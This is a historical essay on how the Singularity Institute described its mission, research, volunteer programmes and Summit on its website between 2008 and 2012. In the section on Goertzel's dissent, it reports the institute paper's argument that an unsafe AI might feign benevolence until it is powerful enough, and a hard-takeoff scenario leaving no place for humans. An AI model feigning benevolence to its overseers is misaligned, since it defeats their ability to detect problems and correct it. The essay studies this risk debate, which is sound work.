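# How singinst.org presented the Singularity Institute, 2008 to 2012

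## The institute, its website and the surviving record

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American charity devoted to the prospect of machines more intelligent than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in July 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins. It still exists, in Berkeley, California, but has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 30 January 2013. For almost twelve years before that, it used the website singinst.org to explain its purpose, ask for money and look for recruits. The old site is no longer at that address, so anyone who wants to know what the institute told the public in 2008 or 2011 has to work from copies, and someone later changed the wording of many of them.

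The fullest chronology is Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki page that Issa Rice began and that relies heavily on old versions of the institute's own pages. According to an early About page that Rice quotes, the institute was incorporated on 27 July 2000 under the State of Georgia's nonprofit code and was funded only by individual donors. It received tax-exempt status in April 2001, and Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* preserves Yudkowsky's announcement. In February 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. MIRI now says that the founders originally aimed to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and that Yudkowsky came to see between 2000 and 2003 that such an AI's values would be a problem.

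The institute was still small in February 2011, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed Jasen Murray and others there and noted total expenses of around $500,000 a year. Four full-time employees earned between $36,000 and $80,000, with Yudkowsky at the top of the range, and about $15,000 a month went on housing and paying short-term volunteers. Income over the previous year was between $500,000 and $700,000, and the investor Peter Thiel had given $250,000 of it, between a third and a half. Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, wrote afterwards that receipts for 2009 were $631,794 and that those for 2010 would be higher. Karnofsky left the other figures unchanged because both sides had agreed to publish them as estimates.

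### The vocabulary of the site

The institute used "Singularity" in a narrow sense. The futures website Explaining the Future attributes to it the definition "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence", and *What is the Singularity?* (2010), a blog post from November of that year, opens with the same words. The post lists AI as the most commonly mentioned route, along with direct links between brains and computers, biological augmentation, genetic engineering, and scanning a brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. The astronomical metaphor comes from an older explanation by the institute, copied out by Nova (2004), in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute*: just as current physics breaks down at the centre of a black hole, our picture of the future breaks down once that future contains minds smarter than ours.

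Other people used the word "Singularity" far more loosely, often to mean technological acceleration in general. Yudkowsky complains on his personal site that the term has picked up "all sorts of unsavory connotations". He says the kind of Singularity he works on has little to do with Moore's Law (the steady growth of computing power), and he advises readers to forget the word.

The *intelligence explosion* is an older and more specific idea. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed that AI beyond some threshold would be able to make itself smarter, would then see improvements it had previously missed, and would continue until it far surpassed human abilities. MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* summarizes Good's argument and notes that later authors called this process "the Singularity". The word therefore has two senses in the institute's texts: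 the creation of a smarter mind, and the runaway improvement that might follow. The two are easy to confuse because, in Good's argument, the first would quickly lead to the second. But someone could accept that smarter-than-human intelligence is coming and still doubt that runaway improvement would follow.

*Friendly AI*, with a capital F, was the institute's name for advanced AI whose goals are stable and good for humanity, not AI with a pleasant manner. Yudkowsky's 2001 announcement, as the Foresight Institute printed it, includes the gloss "goal architectures for benevolence", which reflects the institute's emphasis on how a machine's goals are built.

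LessWrong is an online forum on rationality, the study and practice of thinking with fewer errors. Yudkowsky started it in February 2009, and its first content was his own posts from Overcoming Bias, a blog that Robin Hanson had begun in 2006. LessWrong was separate from singinst.org, but the institute found many of its recruits, donors and critics there. People also posted the institute's announcements on LessWrong, and some of those posts preserve wording that is no longer on the institute's own website.

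### Three leaders

Tyler Emerson became executive director in March 2004 and left early in 2009. According to Timelines, the institute under Emerson moved to California, won Thiel as a donor and started the Singularity Summit, its annual public conference. Emerson was therefore in charge throughout 2008. Modha (2009), a speaker at the October 2008 conference, provides a small outside confirmation in *Videos from Singularity Summit 2008*, thanking the organisers by name and putting Emerson first. Most of the well-known documents about the institute date from after Emerson left, so their tone and plans may not reflect those of the earlier site.

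Michael Vassar's letter to supporters, MIRI's *Introducing Myself* (2009), is dated 16 February, some weeks after Vassar took over as president. Volunteers, donors and would-be researchers were now to write to Vassar instead of Emerson. Vassar had a business degree, came from a company that licensed music online and, according to the letter, had played a major part in arranging matching funds for the institute's 2007 fundraiser. The plan was to build on successes such as the Summit while getting more research done, both inside the institute and through grants to outside scholars.

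Luke Muehlhauser rose from intern in April 2011 to executive director that November. The institute had hired him and Louie Helm, the new director of development, on 1 September, according to an interview that MIRI (2011) published that month. In December, Muehlhauser answered questions from LessWrong users in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*. One asked whether it would look bad to have a former intern in charge. He replied "Not really" and said that people at the institute did not have to pay their dues. Vassar, who was launching a personalised medicine company, no longer ran the institute and gave up his salary, but kept the title of president for a while. Timelines puts his departure in 2012.

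Michael Anissimov had the longest connection to the institute's publicity. He became advocacy director in April 2004 and media director early in 2009, and left in January 2013. Rice could not establish whether he had stayed throughout or had left and come back. Anissimov conducted the September 2011 interview with Muehlhauser and worked on the 2012 redesign of the site. The institute's leaders changed more often than the people who wrote and edited for the public, which is one reason to be careful about crediting a shift in the site's wording to whoever was in charge that year.

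### Three web addresses

The dates for the institute's web addresses come from the Wayback Machine, an Internet Archive service that stores dated copies, or snapshots, of web pages. It takes snapshots of a site at irregular intervals, so they rarely show the exact day of a change. If one snapshot shows a working site and the next forwards visitors elsewhere, the change happened between the two. Rice used the snapshots this way, and the table follows the results in Timelines.

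| Date | What the snapshots show |
|---|---|
| 14 September 2000 | Earliest snapshot of singinst.org, seven weeks after the founding |
| 18 July to 20 October 2011, at least | singularity.org forwards visitors to a page of frequently asked questions on singinst.org |
| 4 February to 4 May 2012, at least | singularity.org forwards visitors to singinst.org |
| Between 16 and 28 June 2012 | The direction reverses, and singinst.org begins forwarding visitors to singularity.org |
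| Between 11 and 28 February 2013 | intelligence.org begins to work |
| 2 March to 4 July 2013, at least | singularity.org forwards visitors to intelligence.org |
| By 4 August 2013 | Singularity University, a separate organisation, runs singularity.org |

Until 2011 singularity.org held a blog that probably had no connection with the institute. The institute first used the domain as a secondary address for singinst.org, then moved its whole site there in June 2012, with a redesign, and stayed for about eight months. MIRI (2013) announced the new name on 30 January 2013, after the sale of the Summit to Singularity University, and promised a move to intelligence.org before 5 March. The institute had been unable to get several other domains, including miri.org. A LessWrong thread from the time, *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, links to the announcement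 at a singularity.org address, so the institute was still publishing there for some weeks under its new name. MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* introduced the new site on 28 February and briefly noted the change.

A link to singularity.org in something written in late 2012 points to a domain that has since passed to another organisation. Links to singinst.org are in some ways safer, since readers can at least use the old addresses to look up archived snapshots.

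### Reading the old site today

Wayback snapshots are the best evidence of what a visitor saw on a given day, because nobody at the institute could edit them afterwards. People were already using them this way while the institute still had its old name. In *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan*, a LessWrong discussion of how the institute had done against its 2011 goals, a commenter used the Wayback Machine to find its 2010 goals and compare the two. The wording of the About page and of a list of 2009 achievements survives in Rice's quotations from the old site. Rice's own sentences in Timelines use "MIRI" for every year back to 2000, so only the passages in quotation marks preserve the name that readers saw.

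The institute moved its blog posts to intelligence.org, where they are easy to find and still bear their original dates. The posts are probably unchanged in most respects, but many now contain a name that did not exist when they were written.

The clearest case is a fundraising appeal of 22 July 2011. The institute's blog sent out its posts by e-mail, and a reader copied this one to a personal blog on 2 August. In that copy, *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011), donors will match "every donation to the Singularity Institute". In MIRI's *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011), the same sentence under the same date has "every donation to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute", although the institute did not take that name until eighteen months later. The opening of MIRI's version also omits a line about a progress bar, tidies the grammar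 of the sentence on Summit registration, and changes the donor Johan Edström's surname to "Edsträm", which looks like damage from moving text between systems.

The July 2012 newsletter, in the version now on MIRI's site (MIRI 2012), opens with a greeting to "Friends of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute". Further down, Anissimov is still "SI Media Director", and a prize jury still comes "from SI". In Vassar's letter of February 2009, he becomes "President of MIRI", gives a contact address at intelligence.org, and mentions a "MIRI-Canada Academic Prize". Judging by this mix of names, someone probably used search-and-replace to change the old full name and "SIAI" but missed "SI". The name has also been replaced on Yudkowsky's personal site, where his complaint about the word "Singularity" now oddly refers to its meaning "back when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was founded".

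Titles changed as well. The institute published its first strategic plan in August 2011. MIRI's page introducing the plan is now titled *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Strategic Plan 2011*, but its web address still contains "singularity-institute". A later note on the page describes the plan as obsolete and refers readers to the priorities for 2013. The address of the September 2011 interview similarly doesn't match its present title, which calls Muehlhauser a "New MIRI Research Fellow".

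The December 2012 newsletter on intelligence.org did not go through the same process. John Maloney forwarded the newsletter to several mailing lists on 18 December 2012. His copy (Maloney, 2012, *December 2012 Newsletter*) and the one on intelligence.org (Singularity Institute, 2012, *December 2012 Newsletter*) are both addressed to "friends of the Singularity Institute" and match almost word for word, down to the misspelling "Singulairty". The website's version adds a list of the donors behind a fundraiser and, above the summary of a paper on AI predictions, a later warning that the findings rest on a dataset error.

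These pairs are somewhat reassuring, because the changes are mostly to names, with some light editing and an occasional correction, and the arguments and figures are the same. But there are only two pairs, and they date from 2011 and 2012. Vassar's letter has no independent copy here, so readers have to take its text largely on trust.

LessWrong copies are generally better, but not perfect. The call for volunteers for summer 2010, *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, still has "SIAI" throughout its closing instructions and gives applicants the address "anna at singinst dot org". An automatic replacement of "singinst.org" would have missed an address spelled out in words. Muehlhauser's video transcript of December 2011 keeps the old name but gives his e-mail address as luke@intelligence.org. The institute's website did not use that domain until 2013, so somebody has edited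 that text too.

The state of the main texts from these years is as follows.

| Text | Surviving copy | Name of the institute in it |
|---|---|---|
| Early About page; achievements of 2009 | Quotations from the old site in Timelines | Old |
| Vassar's letter, February 2009 | intelligence.org | New |
| Call for Visiting Fellows, summer 2010 | LessWrong | Old |
| Fundraising appeal, July 2011 | E-mail copy on a personal blog; intelligence.org | Old in the e-mail copy, new on intelligence.org |
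| Page introducing the strategic plan, August 2011 | intelligence.org | New |
| Interview with Muehlhauser, September 2011 | intelligence.org | New |
| Muehlhauser's video answers, December 2011 | LessWrong | Old, with a newer e-mail address |
| Newsletter, July 2012 | intelligence.org | New, with traces of the old |
| Newsletter, December 2012 | Mailing list; intelligence.org | Old in both |

If a quotation from before January 2013 contains "MIRI" or "Machine Intelligence Research Institute", the original almost certainly had "SIAI", "SI" or "Singularity Institute". The institute's tax returns don't have this problem. Each Form 990, the yearly return that an American charity files with the tax authority, includes a statement of the charity's purpose, and Rice quotes those statements year by year.

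## What the site said the institute was for

The institute changed its stated purpose on its tax returns in 2007 and again in 2010, as the wording quoted in Timelines shows. The table lists those versions beside the mission in its *Strategic Plan* (2011), written for supporters rather than the tax authority.

| Years | Document | Main purpose | Further purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | Form 990 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" | None |
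| 2007–2009 | Form 990 | Develop "safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" | Support new research; foster a research community for general AI and for "Safe and Friendly" AI |
| 2010–2012 | Form 990 | Develop "the theory and particulars of safe self-improving Artificial Intelligence" | Support new research; foster a research community for safe general AI; "otherwise improve the probability of humanity surviving future technological advances" |
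| August 2011 | Strategic plan | "ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society" | None |

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that can handle a wide range of problems, as people can, rather than one specialised task. Until 2006 the institute's only stated purpose was to build one thing. From 2007 it still intended to build it, but it also wanted other researchers to join in, and it hoped to foster a community that would work on AGI in general as well as on safe AI.

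The 2010 wording is more cautious. The institute would now develop the "theory and particulars" of safe AI, which could mean not building a finished machine, and the research community would work only on safe AGI. The clause about humanity's survival doesn't mention AI, so read literally it would cover work against almost any technological danger.

The mission in the 2011 plan assumed that somebody would create smarter-than-human intelligence, without specifying who, and made it the institute's job to see that it turned out well. This didn't rule out building it, and the plan's first strategy was to solve open problems in Friendly AI theory, but the mission no longer committed the institute to making anything. The returns for 2011 and 2012 kept the 2010 wording, so the institute was describing itself to the tax authority as a developer of AI and to its supporters as something closer to a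 guardian. Outsiders tended to describe it as a developer. Wikipedia's article, in a copy posted to a blog in April 2011 as *Singularity Institute* (2011), said the institute was founded to develop safe AI software and to raise awareness of AI's dangers and possible benefits.

### "To accelerate the arrival of the Singularity"

In 2011 a LessWrong user called Giles, who was thinking about donating, found a page on the site that gave a different purpose. It said the institute existed "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity" and so bring its benefits sooner. Giles thought this "gung-ho" and out of keeping with the rest of the site. He e-mailed the institute, and staff told him that the sentence no longer reflected their position. It probably dated from the institute's first years, when it still aimed to speed up progress.

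Giles worried that the sentence would put off donors. He imagined someone who already accepts that AI is dangerous and that hardly anyone is working on the problem. He argued that such a person visits the site looking for a reason not to give, so that they can go back to feeling that everything is basically fine, and that one strange sentence is enough. The visitor wouldn't know that the page was obsolete, and finding out would give them another reason not to donate, because an organisation that hopes to shape humanity's future can't keep its website current.

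He also answered the objection that the institute would already have fixed the site if the site mattered. He said that management might not be perfectly rational, and that donors who searched the accounts for world-saving activity would be unimpressed to find money spent on web pages. Volunteers could do the same work without it appearing in the accounts.

One reply attributed the whole problem to a misunderstanding. It said that "Singularity" in that sentence meant a *good* Singularity, and that writers often left out the adjective for brevity. It added that the institute had since spread the idea of a bad Singularity so successfully that people now read the word either way, which had made the institute's website obsolete. Giles responded by citing the rest of the page, which argued that a Singularity effort backing brain-computer interfaces and self-improving AI might get humanity through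 the transition a few years earlier, saving millions of people who would otherwise die.

Giles had the stronger argument. A missing adjective would explain why the page's author welcomed the Singularity, but not why the passage about saving lives argues for reaching it quickly. Newer texts did include such an adjective. The institute's page on its achievements in 2009 refers to a "beneficial Singularity", and the 2011 plan gives priority to research on "a positive singularity".

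Another participant gave a different defence of haste, arguing that machine intelligence is a race and that a project that slows down on its own will lose. Giles replied that he was asking only whether the site expressed what the institute believed, not which strategy was best. The underlying question had come up earlier, in a comment on *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a Fight Aging! post about the 2006 conference. The commenter understood why a safety-minded group might want to get there before a careless one, but asked why anyone should hurry if disaster was the more likely outcome.

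Louie Helm of the institute conceded that the site was out of date "in spots" and asked Giles for a list of pages, with replacement wording that fitted the institute's "actual values". Others in the discussion suggested that Giles volunteer. He did, and added a note to his post saying that it no longer reflected his attitude and that he would help with the website or whatever else needed doing. Another new volunteer was about to translate the site into French and had to be stopped from translating pages that were due for a rewrite. The August plan listed a redesign of the main site among the institute's own tasks.

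### The research page and the risk paper

The research page was also out of date, though less obviously. The Singularity Institute's *Research Areas* (2011), which a blogger copied on 7 April 2011, describes a programme in two phases. Phase I had three categories: theoretical research, tools and technologies, and system design and implementation. Most of the design work would wait until Phase II, when the institute would focus primarily on designing and engineering an AGI. Until then it would mainly compare existing designs and build a few components for reasoning with probabilities.

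Eight research areas fell under these categories. Some of the theory concerned what the institute called Friendly AI, for example the conditions under which a system's goals stay the same while it rewrites its own code. The institute noted that giving a system the goal of keeping its goals does not guarantee that it will keep them. Researchers would also try to formalize mathematically Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal for deriving an AI's highest goal from the collective desires of a population. They hoped to establish when such a shared volition exists.

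The tools were more practical. In AGISim, a simulated 3D world, AI systems would play tag and copy structures made of blocks before facing situations that tested their ethics. The institute wanted to adapt Lojban, an invented language based on logic, for talking to early AGIs. It also hoped to recruit partners to create programming languages and operating systems whose correctness could be proved.

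Throughout the page, the institute showed concern for ethics and wanted AGI to be safe, but it also wanted AGI sooner. It blamed a shortage of software tools for delaying AGI research and proposed to supply them to outside researchers as well as its own. This is similar to the sentence that bothered Giles, though milder.

By April 2011 the institute had probably abandoned much of this. A user opened a LessWrong discussion that year, *SIAI's Short-Term Research Program*, by quoting a 2007 post from the institute's blog and asking what had come of the work it announced. The post described mathematical work and experiments on programs that modify their own source code. Researchers would apply MOSES, a program-learning system that Moshe Looks had written for a doctorate, to itself so that it improved its own way of learning. A former Visiting Fellow, one of the volunteers the institute housed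 for short stays, answered that as far as they knew it had been Ben Goertzel's project and the institute had dropped it when he left. They said the people now in charge considered practical experiments too unsafe. This account is second-hand, but it fits the narrower wording of the 2010 tax return.

The introductory paper *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is much closer to the newer mission. It cites several web sources accessed in January 2010, so it was finished no earlier than that. In MIRI's copy, the institute's stated aim is to reduce the risk of catastrophe if an intelligence explosion ever happens, and the institute declines to forecast when that might be or whether it will go well. The paper notes that trying to influence the outcome would be pointless if it were already fixed.

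They argued that an AI could be dangerous without hating people. Human survival takes resources, and an AI pursuing some other goal might have its own uses for them. An intelligence explosion could also be sudden. The easy improvements would run out at some point, but if software turns out to be the last missing piece, there may already be enough hardware to run many fast copies. They expected a treaty restricting AI to be very hard to enforce, because the technology offered such large benefits and competitive advantages.

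The institute's main answer was still to promote the development of Friendly AI. To show how an AI's goals could stay stable, the paper uses the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people because he doesn't want people killed now. An AI that already cared about people would likewise have reason to protect that concern when it changed its own code. The paper also recommends research on brain emulation, models of AI risk, and better forecasting and international cooperation. The institute was too small to do all this and hoped to get others started.

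### Goertzel's dissent

Goertzel, an AI researcher who also ran the software company Novamente, became the institute's director of research in 2007, according to Timelines. The Lifeboat Foundation's public biography, *Dr. Ben Goertzel*, describes him as responsible for directing the whole research division. But in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), Goertzel writes that he never directed anything there except OpenCog, an open-source project to build an AGI. The institute and Novamente helped to fund OpenCog from 2008, and eleven interns worked on it that summer with money from Google. The institute's involvement shrank after Vassar took over from Emerson, and Goertzel gave up the title in 2010 but stayed on as an adviser. His years as director coincide with the tax-return wording about AGI and a research community, and the two may be connected.

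Goertzel published the essay on 29 October 2010, after readers influenced by the institute had filled his blog's comments with hopes that OpenCog would fail before it killed everyone. He did not object to most of what the institute did, and he praised its conferences. But he rejected the "Scary Idea", that anyone who builds an advanced AGI without a design proved safe is *highly likely* to bring about the end of the human race.

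Goertzel could find no clear written argument for this, so he assembled one from conversations and online texts. In his version, most possible minds would not care about people. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon drift away from them. Once an AGI reached a certain level, it would probably improve itself very quickly, which people around the institute called a "hard takeoff". Unless its design was provably Friendly, the result would probably have no place for humans.

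Goertzel agreed that the conclusion makes sense if one accepts the premises. He found the claim about possible minds reasonably plausible, but he thought human values were fairly robust, since they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely before an AGI had clearly reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be gradual. He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe, because a proof would rest on current physics, which might be revised, and on a precise definition of "safety", which nobody has. He wanted researchers to build early systems such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, study their ethics as well as their intelligence, and then use what they learned to decide what to do next, which might include pausing.

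The institute's paper answers some of this. It suggested that it might be possible to prove what an AI was *trying* to do, but did not promise proof that things would turn out well. Nobody could show in advance that the chess computer Deep Blue would beat Kasparov, but an inspection could show that it was searching for winning positions. The paper also agreed that human values are too complicated to write down and suggested that an AI should learn them from people, so the two sides were closer on that point than the essay implies.

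They disagreed much more about experiments. According to the paper, an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful enough not to need to, in which case researchers would learn very little from a well-behaved robot maid. Participants in the LessWrong discussion of the 2007 programme debated the same issue using aeroplanes as an analogy. Some thought it absurd to design a safe plane without knowing how to build one, since problems like spin and flutter are so hard to foresee. Others answered that improving practical AI would do almost nothing for Friendly AI and might make matters worse.

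The paper is also more guarded than the view Goertzel attacked. It says that a broad range of AI designs "could" cause human extinction, not that they very probably would. Goertzel made clear that he was summarising what he had heard from many people, not quoting anyone in particular. His complaint about the missing argument still has some force. A LessWrong user who thought the institute deserved support called the paper a very basic introduction that would not satisfy sceptics like Goertzel. This user wanted readers to be able to work out their own probabilities and compare AI with problems such as climate change.

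Not every AGI developer sided with Goertzel. In an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published, the donor Jaan Tallinn told Karnofsky that the institute's most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI. Tallinn recalled Moshe Looks, who wrote MOSES and by then led AGI development at Google, telling AI developers at an Oxford conference that they really should listen to Yudkowsky, annoying as it was to admit that he was right.

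### A shorter name

The research page still had "Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence" in its title when the blogger copied it in April 2011. The August plan has only "Singularity Institute". The institute had already used the short form in its list of achievements for 2009 and its call for volunteers in 2010, but now used it alone in a formal statement of what the organisation was.

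On LessWrong, someone asked whether "Artificial Intelligence" wasn't the most important part of the name. A commenter with no current tie to the institute said that the founders had chosen the old name before they understood the dangers of AI, and that an unambiguous "for" no longer suited an organisation so worried about it. "Singularity Institute *about* Artificial Intelligence" would have sounded odd. The commenter also remembered a joke from 2008, that the institute should declare itself "For or Against" artificial intelligence, depending on which seemed better after due consideration. Dropping "for Artificial Intelligence" removed the awkward preposition, but also the only mention of AI. The only word left to describe the institute's subject was "Singularity", which Giles and the site's defender had just disagreed about.

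## Visiting Fellows, research associates and the Singularity Summit

The institute could pay only a few people, so it used its website and LessWrong to look for others who would work unpaid or in return for housing. It ran a summer intern programme in 2008. In June 2009 it opened the Visiting Fellows programme, and 15 LessWrong readers spent that summer in a large house in Santa Clara, California, with whiteboards and a list of projects.

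### A house for volunteers

Anna Salamon (2009), who worked for the institute and handled the applications, invited a second group that December in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*. Fellows could now come at any time of year. The institute would cover room and board, and airfare for anyone who needed it, but would pay no other stipend. The call for summer 2010 offered similar terms and allowed stays of one week to three months.

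Applicants had to be capable, serious about rationality and passionate about reducing existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Salamon also listed many optional strengths, including brilliance at mathematics, management experience, a legal background and web design skills. Salamon wanted some people who differed from the typical LessWrong reader and might notice what the others were missing. Some capable people had not applied because they thought they weren't good enough, and Salamon told them that such timidity "destroys the world, by failing to save it". The institute stood to lose much more by missing a good candidate than by reading one more application.

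Muehlhauser recalled assuming that he wasn't special enough to apply even as an unpaid fellow, until Louie Helm talked him into it over Skype. As executive director, he gave his viewers the same advice Salamon had given two years earlier, which was to apply and let the institute be the one to say no.

In December 2009, the projects open to fellows included decision theory, academic papers on AI risk, the LessWrong wiki and planning a popular book. Fellows could also edit and publicise The Uncertain Future, a website where visitors could build a mathematical model of how advanced technology might change civilisation over the next century. According to Timelines, work on the site began in 2008, the institute announced a beta version on 12 December 2009, and the code became open source in February 2011. A Swedish software developer who gave up five weeks of holiday to join the 2009 group worked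 on the site, the Summit's website and papers with the researcher Carl Shulman. The summer 2010 fellows were due to help at that year's Summit.

Kaj Sotala, a fellow from April 2010, kept a public diary of the stay. One entry, *Travel diary, days 38-47*, is an interview with Mike Blume, a doctoral student in particle physics who had been in the 2009 group. When Sotala arrived, Blume was looking after the institute's computers while interning at a start-up. In another entry, Yudkowsky, who was making slow progress on his rationality book, came to the house to test whether he wrote faster with someone watching. He did, and he broke his daily record with Sotala beside him. Another fellow, who enjoyed a month's stay and described it in *sing faq*, summed up the institute's work as mostly writing papers about the risks of advanced AI. These accounts are warm, but they come from people who had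 chosen to go, some of whom stayed close to the institute afterwards.

In February 2011 the institute told Karnofsky that the programme was mostly a way to bring interesting people into contact with the staff for a few months. Donations had almost covered its cost of about $15,000 a month. Blume may have been a donor, since a Mike Blume was among the backers of that summer's fundraiser.

Karnofsky's notes contain two incompatible accounts of who received money. In one sentence, all the fellows and Jasen Murray, who ran the programme, get room and board plus $1,500 a month. Two sentences later, only Murray, Peter de Blanc and Steve Rayhawk get the $1,500, and everyone else gets just room and board. The second version is probably right, because it matches the terms Salamon advertised. Some of the staff's corrections went straight into Karnofsky's text, so the later sentence may be a correction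 that nobody reconciled with the earlier one.

### Rationality Boot Camp

Murray also told Karnofsky that the programme in its existing form would end in March 2011. Its replacement, advertised on LessWrong as *Rationality Boot Camp*, was to run from the first week of June until mid-August. The earlier fellows had worked on the institute's projects, but the new recruits would spend ten weeks training themselves, six days a week, again with room, board and airfare covered. They would meditate, exercise together, learn to draw to help them notice details, and practise "Rejection Therapy", making requests they expected people to refuse. Some would end the summer at the Burning Man festival in Nevada. The organisers described the camp as the kind of programme universities would offer if they really wanted to teach people to think, and promised to run controlled comparisons between training methods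 and track the results.

Readers liked the idea more than the plan. One calculated that the camp would fill 660 hours at the pace of army basic training, and asked whether the organisers had enough material, whether any of them had experience as instructors, and why they had chosen drawing over the alternatives. The same reader suggested starting with a week. Another asked whether participants could opt out of exercises. The institute did run a one-week version first, from 28 May to 4 June. The announcement, *Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk* (2011), acknowledged that ten weeks was too long for many people. It also explained that a charity concerned with AI would pay for such a camp because it needed effective people who could do the research or fund it.

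A participant in the longer camp started a blog, and its first entry, *The first four days* (2011), describes the sessions one at a time. The participant asked for free ice cream in at least three shops and found it fun, but doubted that it taught anything. They disliked the idea of people going around Berkeley asking strangers for money. A session on "non-violent communication" made them suspect pseudoscience. Muehlhauser, then an intern, had people stare into each other's eyes for 15 minutes, and the participant couldn't see what the skill was for. Muehlhauser replied on the blog that comfort with eye contact helps when listening, or when talking to high-status people. The participant did find one exercise illuminating, in which people gave their actual reasons for a belief instead of a justification for it.

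The blog is also relevant to the promise to measure results. In one of Salamon's games, people guessed the answer to a trivia question, heard each other's reasoning and guessed again. The participant thought they had changed their own guesses too little and that others had changed theirs too much, but nobody had kept proper records. This was only the second day, so it is weak evidence of how the remaining nine weeks went. Salamon replied that the institute was running the camp mostly to learn how to run such programmes, and that rationality is in some ways easier to learn than to teach. The participant still expected to enjoy the summer, largely because of the ten other people in the house.

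*Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* lists the institute's recent successes, including a "wildly successful" Minicamp, but omits the Boot Camp, which was then in its seventh week. At the end of the summer, Murray resigned to pursue a business opportunity related to making people more effective. The institute was soon planning to hand rationality training to a separate organisation.

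The institute still used the title Visiting Fellow in 2012, but with a narrower meaning. In the July 2012 newsletter, MIRI (2012) invites people to apply for "short periods on research projects" alongside the institute's researchers. The newsletter also lists openings for volunteers, interns, advisers and paid remote researchers.

### Researchers without salaries

The research associates programme, which the institute launched in 2011, cost even less. Associates stayed where they were and kept their own jobs or studies. The institute encouraged their work on Friendly AI, for example by paying for travel to conferences where they presented relevant papers. It couldn't afford to fund them full time, and it said openly that the scheme was attractive because it produced more research for almost no extra spending.

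The Singularity Institute's strategic plan of August 2011 shows how much cost mattered. The institute planned to invite four to eight more associates if its income stayed level, but to hire two more full-time researchers only once fundraising grew by $500,000. The unpaid team was growing in the meantime. That December the Singularity Institute (2011) told supporters that its yearly payroll was about $350,000 and that it had roughly $500,000 in the bank, almost enough to operate for another year without new research staff.

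By July 2012 the institute had recruited "several more" associates. It introduced another four in its December 2012 newsletter, so it had very probably met its target of four to eight. Benja Fallenstein was a mathematics student in Vienna. Mihály Barasz worked at Google, and the newsletter also listed him as a backer of the winter fundraiser. Marcello Herreshoff, a Stanford mathematics graduate, had worked with the institute on and off since 2007. Bill Hibbard, a retired computer scientist from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had just won the institute's $1,000 prize for a paper on safe AI design.

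The associates also made the institute's publication record look better. Early in 2012, a LessWrong post announced that the institute's research fellows and associates had eight peer-reviewed papers forthcoming that year, compared with five published in all previous years combined. It added that the two figures might end up equal if one counted only staff. A later update listed the papers that had appeared.

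| Who counts | Published 2000–2011 | Expected in 2012 | Appeared in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and associates | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Staff only | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The institute did get its eight papers in 2012, but only four were from its original list. The other four on the list slipped to 2013 because of delays in academic publishing, according to the update. Four unlisted papers made up the difference. Two were by Hibbard, whom the institute introduced as a new associate only in December, after he had written them, and another was the study of AI predictions with the dataset error. Without Hibbard's papers the total is six, which is still more than five, though five papers in twelve years was a low figure to compare with. The staff figure also depends heavily on Sotala, who wrote or co-wrote three of the four papers and joined the staff only late in 2012.

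Three of the delayed papers were chapters for *Singularity Hypotheses*, an academic collection. The institute had said in July 2011 that it would publish three chapters in the book in the coming year, but Springer did not publish the book until April 2013. Muehlhauser had predicted such problems in December 2011, when he argued that journals delay papers by four months to two years and make authors spend dozens of hours adjusting sentences after the important work is done. He preferred blog posts and working papers for most research, and estimated that 30 to 40 papers were ready for someone to write. It was therefore odd for the institute to boast about its peer-reviewed papers a few weeks later, although outsiders such as Karnofsky had asked to see such papers.

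### The Summit and its speakers

The Singularity Summit reached far more people than the other programmes. It started at Stanford in 2006, stayed in the San Francisco Bay Area until 2008, and then alternated between there and New York. The dates below come from Timelines, and the talks come from MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page, which lists recordings for each year.

| Date | City | Some of the talks |
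|---|---|---|
| 25 October 2008 | San Jose | Justin Rattner of Intel on Moore's law; Marshall Brain on robots and unemployment |
| 3–4 October 2009 | New York | The philosopher David Chalmers on simulation and the Singularity; Salamon on shaping the intelligence explosion |
| 14–15 August 2010 | San Francisco | James Randi on scientific consensus; Irene Pepperberg on nonhuman intelligence |
| 15–16 October 2011 | New York | Yudkowsky on open problems in Friendly AI; Sonia Arrison on longevity |
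| 13–14 October 2012 | San Francisco | Steven Pinker on the history of violence; Carl Zimmer on "Our Viral Future" |

The institute's own subject took up a small part of the Summit. None of the 15 talk titles for 2008 mentions Friendly AI or the risks of AI, though some speakers may well have discussed them. *sing faq* calls the Summit "more of a grab bag" of lectures for people interested in transhumanism, the movement for using technology to overcome human limits.

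The institute advertised it in equally broad terms. In a July 2009 press release for the New York conference, the Singularity Institute (2009) described the event as devoted to "increasing intelligence and accelerating change", and itself as a nonprofit that studied the benefits and risks of advanced technologies. AI does not appear in either description. The institute was selling tickets using the loose sense of "Singularity" that Yudkowsky complained about. The release also quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, author of *The Singularity Is Near*, calling the Summit "the premier conference on the Singularity". Kurzweil was a founder of the conference and one of its speakers, so he was not an impartial judge.

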